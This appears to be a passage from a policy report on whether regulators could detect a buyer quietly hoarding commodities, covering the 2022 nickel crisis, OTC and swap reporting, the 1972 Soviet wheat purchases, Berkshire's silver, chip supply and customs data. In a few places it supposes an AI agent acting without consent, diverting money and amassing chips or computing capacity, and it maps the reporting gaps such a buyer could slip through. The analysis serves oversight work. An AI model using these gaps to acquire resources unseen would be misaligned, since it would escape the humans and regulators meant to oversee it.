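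Before the nickel crisis, the LME had little power to find out about private deals. In 2020 it gave itself the right to ask about them, but after members objected, it agreed to use that right mainly when it had reasonable grounds to suspect market abuse, according to its *Consultation on OTC Position Reporting for all Physically Deliverable Metals* (2022). A large, lawful position that its owner kept quiet about would not have met that test.

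### Nickel, March 2022

The nickel crisis shows that an exchange can miss very large positions when their holders split them among many firms. Those were short positions, which gain when the price falls, and nobody was using them to hoard nickel.

The LME hired the consultancy Oliver Wyman to investigate and published its review (LME, 2023). Four LME users were each short 13,000 to 24,000 lots of nickel, or 78,000 to 144,000 tonnes at six tonnes a lot. LME warehouses held about 80,000 tonnes on warrant in late February. The short positions had existed for many months, apparently as hedges against a lower price. Home (2023) described the main players as these four and one large financial buyer on the other side.

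Some of the sellers also could not deliver their own product to meet their contracts. These large producers had used LME contracts to hedge nickel pig iron, which is 3–14% pure, but the LME accepts only nickel that is more than 99.8% pure.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February pushed up the prices of most metals, and traders with short positions had to pay margin, the cash that covers losses on an open position. A trader who was short 20,000 lots of nickel lost $120 million for every $1,000 rise in the price of a tonne. On Monday 7 March, nickel rose from $29,770 a tonne to $50,300, which would have cost that trader about $2.5 billion.

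Several large holders failed to pay their banks. Two clients accounted for more than $2 billion of the missed payments on OTC contracts on 7 and 8 March. The banks had sold futures on the exchange to offset their clients' short positions, so a client's default would leave its bank with a losing short position. Banks and brokers therefore rushed to buy, as did some of the clients, which raised the price further and led to more margin calls. Members' own accounts made up 46% of the outright buying on the exchange from 4 to 8 March.

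Nickel passed $100,000 a tonne soon after 6 a.m. on 8 March. The LME suspended trading at 8:15 and later cancelled all of that day's nickel trades.

### What the LME knew and did not ask

Oliver Wyman examined the ten largest short positions. Two were entirely on the exchange, three were entirely OTC, and the other five were a mix, with an average of 52% held OTC. The ten holders used an average of five LME members each, and one used twelve. LME managers told the reviewers that when they had looked into particular large positions, the part on the exchange was big enough to seem like the whole position.

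The exchange's own warning system did not fill the gap. The regulator's limits for nickel were 25,150 lots near delivery and 80,200 lots for later dates, so none of the largest positions broke them. The LME could also ask for an explanation once a trader's position passed 6,000 lots, either for a single delivery date or in total. It routinely asked about single dates but not about totals, because it was looking for attempts to corner a particular date. On 4 March, five holders had net short positions above 6,000 lots on the exchange alone.

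Oliver Wyman concluded that the LME could have found the OTC positions by asking systematically about the totals, including those in members' own accounts. The positions were fragmented, but the LME also had clues that it did not follow up. The same failure to follow up clues would have helped a patient buyer with a modest amount due on each of many dates.

On 14 February, three weeks before the crisis, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese producer Tsingshan had large short positions and that a "mystery stockpiler" was said to hold 50–80% of the nickel in LME warehouses. Most market participants believed the reports about the short positions. The concentration of metal was more visible than the short positions because the exchange had records of warrants, and the review found that three entities owned 89% of them.

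For a short position, the four dates run from the first sales to the point where the holders have bought their way out:

| | Selling began | First warning to an authority | First compulsory measure | End of the holders' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel shorts | Many months before March 2022 | By 14 February 2022, through press reports | Evening of 7 March 2022, when the LME capped the premium for prompt delivery and let sellers postpone delivery | After 8 March 2022; the five largest holders were still short 57,000 lots at the close on 7 March |

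The measures of 7 March gave the sellers relief but did not require any of them to reduce a position. They came at least three weeks after the public warning.

### The fine, and what bank regulators might have seen

In its *Final Notice* (2025), the FCA fined the exchange £9,245,900 for weak controls on volatility, after a 30% discount for settling. This was the FCA's first enforcement action against a UK investment exchange. At about 4:49 a.m. on 8 March, junior staff in Hong Kong had switched off the automatic price bands that were blocking trades at extreme prices. Nickel then rose from $60,000 to more than $101,000 in under an hour and a half. Senior managers did not learn that the bands had been off until about a day later.

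The FCA accepted that the LME could not see the OTC positions at the time and did not fine it for that. However, it identified the interaction between OTC trades and the exchange as the largest driver of volatility. The LME's response, carried in Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*, likewise said that the effects of large OTC positions had spilled over onto its market.

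The banks' regulators might have been able to see the positions even if the exchange couldn't. A bank's supervisor can generally demand details of everything a customer owes the bank, including loans and late payments. In Britain, the Bank of England supervises the LME's clearing house and, through its Prudential Regulation Authority, the country's main banks. It commissioned its own review of the clearing house after the crisis. Britain also kept European rules that have required firms since 2014 to report derivatives to central databases, which regulators can search. The LME has no legal mandate to oversee the OTC market, so Oliver Wyman recommended that it work with that market's regulators.

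This argument is convincing for one bank's share of the position but less so for the total. LME members include global banks, regional banks and specialist metal traders, so supervisors in several countries might have had to combine their records to add up a position split among twelve members.

Bank supervisors also look mainly for customers who might not pay. That could have led them to the nickel sellers, because more than one had already lost a large amount relative to its equity by early March. They would be much less likely to notice Northgate, because a buyer gains when the price rises, so a copper shortage would make it look like a better customer. The nickel positions became impossible to ignore when their holders ran short of cash, which might never happen to a well-funded hoarder.

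### Weekly reports from LME members

The LME began collecting daily reports of OTC nickel positions on 14 March 2022, and in June it decided to require weekly reports for all its physically delivered metals. Weekly reporting began on 5 September 2022, as the LME's *The Monthly Prompt September 2022* (2022) confirmed. S&P Global's *LME to introduce OTC reporting, accountability levels despite members' concerns* (2022) gave the original start date of 18 July, which the LME's *Extension to Implementation of OTC Reporting and Accountability Levels* (2022) postponed because members needed more time.

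LME members must report their own OTC positions and those of their affiliates, with details of the counterparties. The proposal behind the rule had no minimum position size, and members would have to name the ultimate beneficial owner unless the law, such as a bank secrecy rule, prevented them. They would file each Monday, using positions at the close of the previous business day. The rule text (LME, 2022) allows the exchange to change the frequency, so it could require daily reports in a tense market. In 2023 the LME replaced encrypted emails with a secure data channel and added a field to the form, according to its *Weekly OTC Position Reporting Changes to Reporting Method and Format* (2023).

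If all five of Northgate's banks were LME members, the exchange would now receive five reports of 200 lots under the company's name and could add them up to 1,000. If two of the banks were neither members nor affiliates of members, the exchange would find only 600 lots. Customers don't have to report their own contracts, and neither do companies that deal directly with each other without a member.

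The proposal also left out some private contracts. It covered contracts that settle in cash against an LME price and contracts that deliver LME warrants or similar warehouse receipts. A smelter's agreement to send copper to a factory every month does not seem to fit either description, even if the price comes from the LME.

In 2022 the LME suggested that members might eventually go beyond weekly reports and report every OTC trade, along with daily positions. But its December 2025 paper on position management proposed no change to members' OTC reporting duties, and the new British regime left the weekly reports in place when it took effect on 6 July 2026.

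The regime did change how the exchange tests the figures. Since 2022 the LME had been able to compare OTC positions with its accountability levels, alone or together with exchange positions. The new accountability thresholds replaced those levels, and the LME now checks a trader's exchange position, its OTC position and the two combined.

The copper threshold near delivery is 9,000 lots. A trader that had bought 5,000 lots on the exchange and 5,000 from banks would be under the threshold on each separate figure but over it on the combined one. A bank that had sold 10,000 lots to its customers and bought 10,000 on the exchange would have a combined position of zero, but both separate figures would be over the threshold. Some firms asked the LME to look only at the combined figure. The LME refused in its *Decision Notice* (2026) on position limits, because it also wanted early warning of risks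 in the OTC market.

Another new test adds up a trader's positions across delivery dates and takes the highest running total. In an LME example, a trader has a net position of 3 lots near delivery and zero for all later dates combined, but the running total reaches 13 at the one-year mark. This could happen if the trader bought 10 lots for delivery within the year and sold 10 for delivery after that. The older practice of asking about one date at a time could miss this build-up.

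These rules would probably have revealed the nickel positions in time. The LME's December 2025 draft set the nickel thresholds at 5,500 lots near delivery and 6,000 lots for later dates. The exchange subsequently raised the limit for later dates, but the smallest of the four big shorts was 13,000 lots. Weekly reports would have been too slow to follow the squeeze, which took three trading days, but the positions had been there for months.

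Northgate is a harder case because its 1,000 lots are far below the copper threshold, so the LME could know the total and still have no reason to ask about it. The exchange's position limits apply only to its own contracts, so OTC positions have no fixed maximum, although the LME can ask about a large one and even order that it be reduced. The FCA's former limits also covered OTC contracts, although some market participants understood that many OTC positions fell outside them.

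### Swap data repositories in the United States

The United States has a wider record of private derivatives, but getting one trader's total from it takes more work. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, firms have had to report their swaps to repositories, which private companies run under the CFTC's supervision. The dealer usually files the report, which identifies both parties, normally by their legal entity identifiers (LEIs), and gives the product, quantity, price and dates. The CFTC can see the parties' names, but the public data show prices and sizes without them.

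Suppose Northgate has bought 300 copper futures on Comex and also has swaps on 500 tonnes of copper with each of five dealers. To find its combined position, an analyst would have to:

1. search every repository for Northgate's LEI and those of its subsidiaries;
2. remove any swaps that have ended, and take account of any changes to the rest;
3. convert the remaining 2,500 tonnes into about 220 Comex contracts;
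4. add these to the 300 futures in the large trader reports, for a total of 520.

An analyst can use the LEI to match a firm's swaps with its futures positions if the futures records carry the same code or the analyst can link the code to the right account. Converting the swaps into futures equivalents is easy for a plain copper contract but harder for an option or a basket of metals. Since the CFTC ended the Part 20 reports in July 2026, firms no longer routinely send it swap positions they have already converted.

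Unlike the LME's record, the American one does not depend on exchange membership, so Northgate could not drop out of it merely because its dealers did not belong to Comex. However, American law generally does not treat a sale of goods for later delivery as a swap if the parties intend to settle it physically. The repositories therefore cover a swap that pays Northgate when copper rises, but not an ordinary contract to deliver 25,000 tonnes of copper to its warehouse, even though the delivery contract is the one that would add to a hoard.

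### Commodity contracts on decentralised platforms

Some commodity contracts now trade without any bank or broker to report them. Hyperliquid, for example, is a trading platform that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. It is known for perpetual contracts, which follow a price but never expire. If a perpetual contract on oil trades above the oil price, buyers make regular payments to sellers, which encourages selling and pulls the contract's price back down. If it trades below, sellers pay buyers.

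At a House committee hearing on 16 April 2026, several lawmakers asked CFTC chairman Michael Selig how the agency saw its role in regulating decentralised commodity platforms such as Hyperliquid, according to S&P Global's *US CFTC chair vows enforcement amid oil futures trading scrutiny* (2026). Selig replied that the law gave the CFTC broad authority over such markets and that the agency was seeking public comment on further rules. FIA's *CFTC chief defends oversight Congress presses insider trading risks* reports that lawmakers also questioned whether the agency was equipped to police newer products.

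In August, the Hyperliquid Policy Center and the company TradeXYZ asked the CFTC to create a regulated path for perpetual contracts on crude oil in the United States. The Block's *Hyperliquid Policy Center, TradeXYZ urge CFTC to create path for US oil* (2026) reports that they cited the value of round-the-clock trading during that year's supply shocks in the Middle East. They also asked what a "business day" means for such a market. The question affects surveillance too, because existing position reports follow the business day.

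Each of the five banks in Northgate's arrangement knows the customer's name but not the total. On Hyperliquid, anyone can look up a wallet's position on the public ledger, but the ledger doesn't show who owns the wallet or which wallets have the same owner. A regulator might therefore notice a huge oil position within minutes but be unable to tell who holds it.

An AI agent acting without anyone's consent could more easily get a crypto wallet than an account with a futures broker, which has to check its customers' identities. But a perpetual contract never delivers any oil or metal. The agent could profit from a price rise, but it would still need a seller and somewhere to store the goods to build a hoard.

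## Buying the goods directly

The most direct way to build a hoard is to buy from a producer or merchant, pay in full and keep the goods in private storage. A buyer who does this needs no futures account, exchange warrant or swap, and so would not appear in any of the reports described so far.

Large buyers have bought commodities this way. In the summer of 1972, the Soviet Union contracted for about 11.7 million tonnes of American wheat, and American officials were slow to grasp the size of the purchase. In 1997 Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, began buying silver and eventually acquired more than a fifth of a year's world supply. It disclosed the purchases only after it had stopped buying.

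### The records of one purchase

Suppose Northgate Storage, the invented copper buyer, gets 500 tonnes from a merchant for $5 million. It hires a haulier to take the metal to a rented warehouse and insures it there. The deal produces at least five records:

| Record | What it shows | Who reads it besides the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Buyer, seller, tonnage and price | Tax officials, usually only in an audit |
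| Bank payment | Payer, payee and amount | The bank's anti-money-laundering staff |
| Warehouse receipt | Depositor, tonnage and place | Usually nobody |
| Insurance policy | Value and location | Usually nobody |
| Freight document | Sender, receiver, weight and route | Customs officers, if the goods cross a border |

Invoices are the most informative of these, and some countries collect them as companies issue them. Since 2019 Italy has required most businesses to send their invoices through a system run by the tax authority. The authority therefore has the raw data to add up one company's copper purchases from every Italian supplier. But the system is meant to catch unpaid value-added tax, and a company hoarding copper may well pay that tax and so not be flagged.

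American banks must tell the Treasury's FinCEN about transactions they suspect involve crime. A metal storage company paying a metal merchant is unlikely to arouse suspicion. The bank's checks are more useful against an AI agent acting without anyone's consent, because the owner of the money it diverts may complain.

Hazardous goods are easier to trace. An American site that holds 10,000 pounds or more of most hazardous chemicals, including diesel fuel, generally has to file a yearly inventory with emergency planners and the local fire department. A large private fuel store should therefore be on record, though with safety officials rather than market regulators. Stored copper generally requires no such filing. The insurer may have the best outside estimate of a copper hoard, since it wants to know how much value one fire could destroy.

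Fifty purchases of this size would give Northgate its 25,000 tonnes. Its accounts would show the total, and its bank could probably work it out, but no market regulator routinely receives these records.

The CFTC can issue a special call requiring a trader to report its cash-market and over-the-counter positions, as John Mielke, then the agency's director of market surveillance, explained in *CTFC Surveillance of the Silver Market*, an article for the London Bullion Market Association. However, the CFTC's rule on cash-market records applies to traders who hold a reportable futures position. Northgate has none, so the agency would probably have to open an investigation and issue a subpoena, which would first require a reason for suspicion.

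### Six exporters and one buyer

The best official account of the 1972 wheat sales is *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*, a 1974 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In July and August 1972, the Soviet grain trading agency, Exportkhleb, signed fixed-price contracts with six American exporters, worth about $700 million in all.

| Seller | Million bushels | Million tonnes |
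|---|---|---|
| Continental Grain | 196.6 | 5.35 |
| Louis Dreyfus | 82.7 | 2.25 |
| Cargill | 73.5 | 2.00 |
| Cook Industries | 33.1 | 0.90 |
| Bunge | 22.0 | 0.60 |
| Garnac | 20.2 | 0.55 |
| Total | 428.1 | 11.65 |

The total was about two-thirds of the 650 million bushels that the Department of Agriculture had expected the United States to export to all countries that fiscal year. Even Continental, the largest seller, accounted for less than half of the total. The exporters were competitors, and the government did not require them to report export sales.

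GAO looked for signs that the exporters had expected a huge Soviet order. Five of the six voluntarily let it examine their records, but Louis Dreyfus refused, and GAO had no legal right to insist. On 4 July, the day before the first sale, the five had together promised to sell about 6.5 million bushels more hard winter wheat than they had bought. If they had expected a huge order, they would have bought wheat in advance while it was cheap. They then sold the Soviet Union 316 million bushels of hard winter wheat and had to buy most of it as prices rose. They estimated that their results on these sales ranged from a profit of 2 cents a bushel to a loss of 1.9 cents, and GAO thought the estimates were reasonably accurate.

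These positions may explain why the purchase stayed quiet. An exporter that has sold wheat it does not yet own will pay more for that wheat if other traders learn of the sale, so it has its own reason to keep quiet. A buyer dealing with such sellers gets some secrecy without asking for it. A merchant that sells Northgate copper from existing stock has less to lose from talking.

American officials knew that the Soviet Union would buy some grain, because on 8 July the two governments had signed a credit agreement under which it would purchase at least $200 million worth in the first year. The Department of Agriculture also knew that the Soviet wheat crop was in trouble, but according to GAO it was apparently unaware that the Soviet Union meant to buy so much wheat. The wheat contracts alone were worth about three and a half times the agreed minimum for all grain.

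### A subsidy that hid the price rise

A very large purchase normally raises the price the buyer pays. In 1972 the US government absorbed much of the increase by paying exporters a subsidy meant to cover the gap between the American price and a target export price of about $1.63 a bushel. It also assured exporters that the subsidy would continue.

On 3 July, hard winter wheat cost $1.68¼ at an American port, and a 5-cent subsidy brought the export price down to $1.63¼. By 2 August the port price had risen to $1.80¾, but the subsidy had risen to 17 cents, so anyone watching only the export price would have seen it rise by just half a cent, to $1.63¾.

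The department let the target price rise from the second week of August and suspended the subsidy on 22 September. It had budgeted $67 million for the year but paid about $316 million, including roughly $160 million on the Soviet sales. *The Russian Wheat Deal Hindsight vs. Foresight*, an October 1973 article, notes that the auditors thought exporters could have made many of that year's sales with smaller subsidies.

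The department set the subsidy rate every day and could see how much more it was paying, which was itself a warning. But it could calculate the next day's rate without asking who was causing the increase.

### Reports in another office

The government also had more direct information. The Commodity Exchange Authority, the CFTC's predecessor and part of the same Department of Agriculture, required grain merchants with large futures positions to report their cash business every week, including the wheat they owned and their fixed-price commitments to buy and sell. The report from an exporter that had just promised the Soviet Union 70 million bushels should have shown a huge jump in sales commitments.

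The officials who ran the subsidy did not receive these statements. The assistant secretary responsible told the auditors that he had only recently learned the data were available and had been getting them since about July 1973, a year after the first sale.

He and the head of the Commodity Exchange Authority argued that the statements would not have helped much, because they did not separate export sales from domestic ones and a weekly report could come too late when events moved quickly. GAO accepted both limitations and added that the Authority might not have checked the filings properly. GAO still concluded that officials who had compared the figures would have realised sooner that the exporters had made unusually large sales. This seems right, since the sales continued into August and several weekly reports would have been due before they ended.

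Like the later Form 204, the weekly statement applied only to companies that also had large futures positions. It could have exposed the Soviet purchases because the sellers hedged on American exchanges, even though the buyer did not need to trade there. Northgate's merchants might similarly appear in futures data even if Northgate never did, but a modern futures report would not reveal which customer they were buying for.

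### The export sales reporting law

After its first investigation, in July 1973, GAO recommended a system for alerting the government to large sales to countries with state-run economies before the grain was shipped, according to its later testimony to Congress. Congress went further in the Agriculture and Consumer Protection Act of August 1973, which required exporters to report sales to all countries. Weekly reports began that October.

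The Department of Agriculture still runs the system. As of 2025, exporters of wheat, corn, soybeans and certain other farm goods had to report every sale weekly. They also had to report by the next business day if they sold at least 100,000 tonnes of one commodity to one destination in a day, or at least 200,000 tonnes in a reporting week. The daily threshold for soybean oil was 20,000 tonnes. The department publishes totals by commodity and destination but keeps individual companies' reports confidential.

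This system adds together the sales of rival exporters, which nobody did in 1972. Even Garnac, the smallest of the six sellers, sold the Soviet Union about 550,000 tonnes, so under today's rule its sales would appear in the weekly figures and any very large contract would be known by the next business day.

The early results were less impressive. In their 1976 testimony, the auditors described a follow-up review that covered Soviet purchases in October 1974 and July 1975 and a survey of 325 agricultural exporters. They expected to tell Congress that the reporting system needed more accurate and timely data on foreign demand. They also found that officials had improvised in a crisis to handle the large sales of 1972 and 1974. Reporting was already compulsory when the 1974 sales took place, so the government had the information but still had to work out what to do with it.

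The Soviet purchases of 1977 exposed a different weakness. American forecasters expected a Soviet grain harvest of about 215 million tonnes that year, but in early November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced one of about 194 million. By then Soviet buyers had quietly arranged large imports, apparently largely through grain companies' affiliates outside the United States. The reporting duty fell on exporters in the United States. A foreign affiliate could agree to supply grain without specifying its country of origin, so an order eventually filled with American grain could be missing from the American figures for some time. The system therefore seems to have detected the purchases late and only in part.

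It would also miss a hoard inside the country. If Northgate bought a million tonnes of wheat from farmers in Kansas and stored it there, there would be no export sale to report. No comparable system covers copper.

### Berkshire's silver

On 3 February 1998, Berkshire announced that it owned 129,710,000 ounces of silver, or about 4,030 tonnes. It had made its first purchase on 25 July 1997 and its last on 12 January 1998. Buffett and his deputy, Charlie Munger, had concluded that people were using more silver than mines and recycling supplied and that the price would have to rise. The dealer JM Bullion reprints the full statement.

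Berkshire bought through a single broker, for delivery in London. It wrote that it bought only after the price had dipped and that none of its purchases set a new high. A patient hoarder would probably buy the same way, though Berkshire, as an investor, meant to profit from a higher price.

For most of that time, Berkshire Hathaway held contracts for silver but little of the metal itself. Its 1997 accounts show that it had signed forward contracts (private agreements to buy at a later date) for delivery in the first quarter of 1998. At the end of December these covered 111.2 million ounces, worth about $665 million. It added another 18.5 million ounces in January.

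Sellers therefore had to find 129.7 million ounces of silver within a few weeks. They had delivered 87.5 million by the time of the announcement and owed the other 42.2 million by 6 March. The total was more than the 103.7 million ounces in all of Comex's warehouses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buffett Reveals Huge Stake in Silver Market for Berkshire*.

### What traders suspected

Traders had noticed that Comex silver stocks had fallen by nearly half in a year, to their lowest level in 12 years. While Berkshire was buying, the price rose by 27%, from $4.32 to $5.48 an ounce, and reached $6.61 on the day of the announcement. Some traders had been alleging manipulation for weeks.

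They suspected the broker, a commodity trading firm called Phibro. In late January the New York law firm Lovell & Stewart sued Phibro and others, alleging that buyers were taking silver out of Comex warehouses and shipping it to London, where the vaults published no stock figures, to make supplies look tighter than they were. Phibro denied manipulating the market, and on 30 January the head of Comex's parent exchange told reporters there was "absolutely no basis" for the allegations.

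The day after Berkshire's announcement, Phibro admitted that it had been Berkshire's broker (Paterson, 1998, *Buffett caught up in silver price row*). The traders had correctly identified who was placing the orders but not who the silver was for. *Buffet buying pushes silver to $7.05 an ounce*, in The Irish Times, quotes one trader who felt that the news had answered most of the questions about the silver market in recent months.

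The cost of borrowing silver was probably the clearest sign of a shortage. CPM Group's *Commodity Closeup* put the annual rate for a three-month loan at more than 20% in early February, compared with a normal 2%. At $7 an ounce, a refiner who borrowed 1,000 ounces for three months would have paid about $350 instead of $35.

Even so, it was hard to infer a hoard from these signs. CPM, a metals research firm, estimated that silver users had needed 799 million ounces in 1997, while refiners and other sources had supplied only 585 million. This was the eighth annual shortfall in a row, so falling stocks and rising prices had an ordinary explanation. Berkshire itself had bought silver because of this shortage.

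### What the authorities did about the silver

Mielke's article lists what would lead the CFTC to ask about traders in London: unusual price movements or price relationships, extraordinarily large positions in US futures, or a credible market rumour. By late January most of these signs had appeared in the silver market, and the agency could have questioned Phibro, an American firm. But the signs became strong when Berkshire was taking delivery, after it had finished buying.

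Berkshire said it was making the announcement because of recent price movements and because it had received inquiries about its ownership of silver. It did not say who had asked, so a regulator may have been among them. The Bank of England confirmed on 4 February that it was monitoring the market but would not say whether it had called a meeting with the London bullion association, according to Business Standard's *Boe Monitoring Surging Silver Mkt* (1998). CFTC's *The Year in Review*, which covers the agency's 1998 fiscal year, describes the Sumitomo copper settlement at length and does not mention silver.

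Berkshire may have done nothing punishable. It is not known to have lied, and it offered more time, for "a modest fee", to any seller who had trouble delivering. The London Metal Exchange now requires dominant holders to make a similar concession. The Independent observed that the absence of "bothersome disclosure requirements" had helped Berkshire.

Berkshire would have had to reveal the silver soon anyway, because it normally published such information in its annual report, which was due the next month. It faced that deadline only because it had public shareholders and the position was large enough to report. A year later its annual report gave no figure for silver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silver Sinks as Buffett Keeps Mum; Gold Falls Too*. Banks and other large holders took the silence as a bad sign for the price. In 2006 Buffett told shareholders that he had both bought and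 sold the silver very early (iTiger's *Berkshire Hathaway Once Had a Big Silver Investment*).

| | Buying began | First warning to an authority | First compulsory measure | End of the holder's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet wheat | 5 July 1972 | July 1972, inferred from the weekly reports that exporters owed the Commodity Exchange Authority | None against the buyer; Agriculture suspended the subsidy on 22 September 1972 | No forced end; shipments ran into July 1973 |
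| Berkshire's silver | 25 July 1997 | By 30 January 1998, when the exchange responded to traders' allegations | None | By spring 2006, when Berkshire had sold the silver |

Both buyers were discovered because they bought so much. Exportkhleb's orders forced exporters to buy wheat on the open market, and Berkshire's contracts forced sellers to find silver that was already scarce. Northgate would put much less strain on its market. The 25,000 tonnes of copper it plans to buy is about 0.1% of the world's annual refined output of roughly 27 million tonnes. To match Berkshire's share of the silver supply, Northgate would have to buy about 6 million tonnes, or 240 times as much.

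London's vaults have become less secret since then. The LBMA has published monthly totals of the gold and silver they hold since 2017. A transfer of 4,000 tonnes into London would now be visible within weeks, but the figures do not identify the owners, and the total does not change when silver changes owners inside a vault.

### Memory chips and other goods without a large futures market

An AI system that wanted to expand its computing capacity would have more use for chips and electrical equipment than for silver. These goods have no large futures market, so they have no daily position reports, exchange warehouses or position limits. But they tend to have few manufacturers, and a manufacturer knows who its large customers are.

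A single customer can seek a large share of the world's supply of a good. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of DRAM, the working memory in computers. The companies were aiming for up to 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month, which press estimates put at as much as 40% of world DRAM output. This was a target for future production, not memory OpenAI had already bought, and OpenAI had an obvious use for it in its planned data centres.

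The plan became public because the companies chose to announce it when OpenAI's chief executive met South Korea's president in Seoul. OpenAI was a private company with no general duty to publish its supply contracts. Its suppliers were listed and had to disclose certain large contracts to investors, but such disclosures do not always name the customer.

Samsung demonstrated this in July 2025, when it disclosed a contract worth about $16.5 billion to make chips for a customer it did not name. Elon Musk posted within hours that the customer was Tesla. Without his post, investors would have known the contract's size and length but not the buyer.

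Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, likewise reported that three direct customers each accounted for more than a tenth of its sales in the year to January 2025, and identified them only by letters. A direct customer may also be a manufacturer that builds the chips into servers for somebody else. Nvidia may know where those servers go, but its accounts do not show it.

Power transformers would be awkward to hoard. Manufacturers build large ones to order, often for a particular site, and delivery can take two years or more. A buyer would have to specify the voltage and other technical details in advance, and the manufacturer might wonder why a customer with no power project was ordering 50 units. But it would have no general duty to report its doubts, and it might want the sale.

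Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of them essential for strong magnets. Producers sell most of them through private contracts, and trade publications estimate prices by asking buyers and sellers. World production of some, such as dysprosium, is only a few thousand tonnes a year, so a purchase of a few hundred tonnes could raise the price noticeably. China refines most of the world's supply and licenses exports of several of these metals, so its government may know more about foreign buyers than any market regulator does.

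In all these markets, the seller is the outsider most likely to notice a hoard. It is well placed to do so when it makes most of the product. When the order is split among several suppliers, each knows only its own part, as the grain exporters did in 1972, and competition law discourages rivals from comparing their customers' orders. A supplier that did notice would also have to decide whether to question a customer who was paying in full.

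### Futures on computing power

Computing capacity may soon have a regulated futures market. On 19 August 2026 the CFTC asked for public comment on derivatives based on it, according to Cooley's *CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting*. CFTC chairman Michael Selig wants a framework that treats computing capacity as a commodity, with reliable prices and a way for companies to hedge.

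The agency's new advisory committee met the next day. *CFTC's New AI Playbook* (Lothian, 2026) reports that the strongest advocates were Raghu Yarlagadda, who runs the digital asset firm FalconX, and Don Wilson, who founded the trading firm DRW. They argued that companies were spending huge sums on data centres with no way to protect themselves against price changes. Wilson added that hedging would lower the cost of capital and help the United States compete with China. Both men run firms that could profit from trading such contracts, but their claim that companies need a hedge is plausible.

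How much regulators would learn from the contracts depends on their terms. Suppose each contract covered 1,000 hours' use of one type of AI chip and settled in cash against the average rental price. A company planning to rent 10,000 of these chips for 30 days would need 7.2 million chip-hours, so it could fix its costs by buying 7,200 contracts. If the CFTC set a reporting level anywhere near the 100 contracts it uses for copper, the agency would learn the company's name the next morning.

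A company that had bought 10,000 chips outright would have no rent to pay, so it would have no reason to buy the futures contracts. If it rented its chips to others, it might sell futures to protect its income, and would then appear in the reports as a seller. If it kept the chips for its own use, it would not need to trade at all. The reports would therefore be more useful for identifying AI developers that depend on rented capacity than for finding a private stock of chips.

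Computing time also differs from copper in that it can't be stored. An idle hour on a chip is lost, so a hoarder would have to hold the chips themselves or long leases on them. A contract that ended in delivery of capacity would show who had taken it, at least for the period of the contract. The exchange would also have to estimate how much capacity could be delivered, and that estimate would help regulators judge whether one holder's share was unusual.

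A trusted rental price for AI chips could help detect even buyers who stay out of the futures market. If rents rose sharply while new data centres were opening, analysts would have reason to ask where the capacity was going. As with silver in 1997, they would first have to rule out ordinary demand, which has been growing very quickly.

Members of the advisory committee mostly opposed special rules for trading by AI. Tom Sexton, head of the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, argued that the priority was identifying who was responsible for an order, whether it came from a spreadsheet or an advanced model. Mike Belshe, chief executive of the digital asset company BitGo, warned that collecting unnecessary sensitive data creates a target for hackers. The same objection would apply to a central register of AI chip owners.

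A futures market in computing power would also strengthen the CFTC's legal position. American law defines a commodity to include services and rights in which people trade futures, now or later. A listed contract would make it much harder to dispute that computing power qualifies. The ban on manipulating commodity prices covers cash markets as well as futures, so the agency could then investigate someone who tried to rig chip rents through private leases. It would still have no routine record of those leases, and a buyer who only wanted the chips would not be manipulating prices.

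## Customs declarations and export controls

A market regulator may never learn of a private copper purchase, but if the copper crosses a border, someone must declare to customs what it is, how much there is and who is importing it. But no published customs rule directs officials to look for a buyer who keeps importing more of an ordinary metal.

### One container of copper

A 20-foot shipping container can carry about 25 tonnes of copper, or one LME lot. Suppose Northgate Storage, the invented copper buyer, fills one in Chile with copper worth $250,000 and ships it to Houston. Northgate would need 1,000 containers to ship its full 25,000 tonnes.

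The shipping line sends its cargo manifest to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) at least 24 hours before loading. CBP's *Importer Security Filing and Additional Carrier Requirements* (2008) also requires Northgate to file details in advance, including the seller, the buyer, the delivery address, the country of origin and the importer of record (the party legally responsible for the declaration and the duty). The logistics glossary *Importer Security Filing (ISF)* gives the full list. CBP said the rule was meant to help keep terrorist weapons out of the country. Goods sent by air, as many computer parts are, need a shorter advance filing that covers their weight, quantity and description.

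When the ship reaches Houston, Northgate or its customs broker declares the copper's value, quantity and tariff code. Refined copper cathode, the flat sheets that refineries produce, has the code 7403.11. The first six digits of a tariff code mean the same thing in nearly every trading country.

CBP's Automated Targeting System checks these records as they arrive. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), the system uses risk-based scenarios to compare cargo information with law enforcement and intelligence data. According to an older CBP description, it also considers the past behaviour of the parties to each shipment. A high score may lead an officer to hold the container, X-ray it or open it. CBP examines only a few percent of sea containers this closely. CBP's *Privacy Impact Assessment* lists the results of cargo examinations among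 the records the system keeps.

The European Union has a similar process. Carriers send an entry summary to a shared system called ICS2, and national customs officers analyse it for safety and security risks before the goods arrive. The importer then files a full declaration in one member state, using an identification number that is valid across the EU.

### What the score is for

The EU's customs code defines risk as the likelihood and impact of an event that would prevent customs from applying the law correctly, harm the financial interests of the EU or its members, or threaten safety, health, the environment or consumers. This definition covers unpaid duty, banned drugs, a sanctioned buyer and an unsafe toy, but not a large stock of legally imported copper. The U.S. Code's *Automated Targeting System* likewise directs officials to analyse shipping data "to identify high-risk cargo for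 inspection".

CBP's detailed scoring rules are secret, so one of them could respond to a buyer's growing total. A new company that suddenly imports hundreds of containers might well attract attention, because fraudsters use new companies to import goods and then disappear before paying the duty. But Northgate could remove that suspicion by paying the duty. If the system gives weight to past behaviour, the company's thousandth honestly declared container would probably get a lower risk score than its first.

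Customs services add up quantities when a law requires it. Under a tariff-rate quota, for example, a country might charge a low duty on the first 10,000 tonnes of a product imported each year and a higher duty on the rest. Customs has to keep a running total to know when the higher rate begins. That total usually covers all importers together, so it doesn't show whether one company has bought a lot.

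### Adding up one buyer's imports

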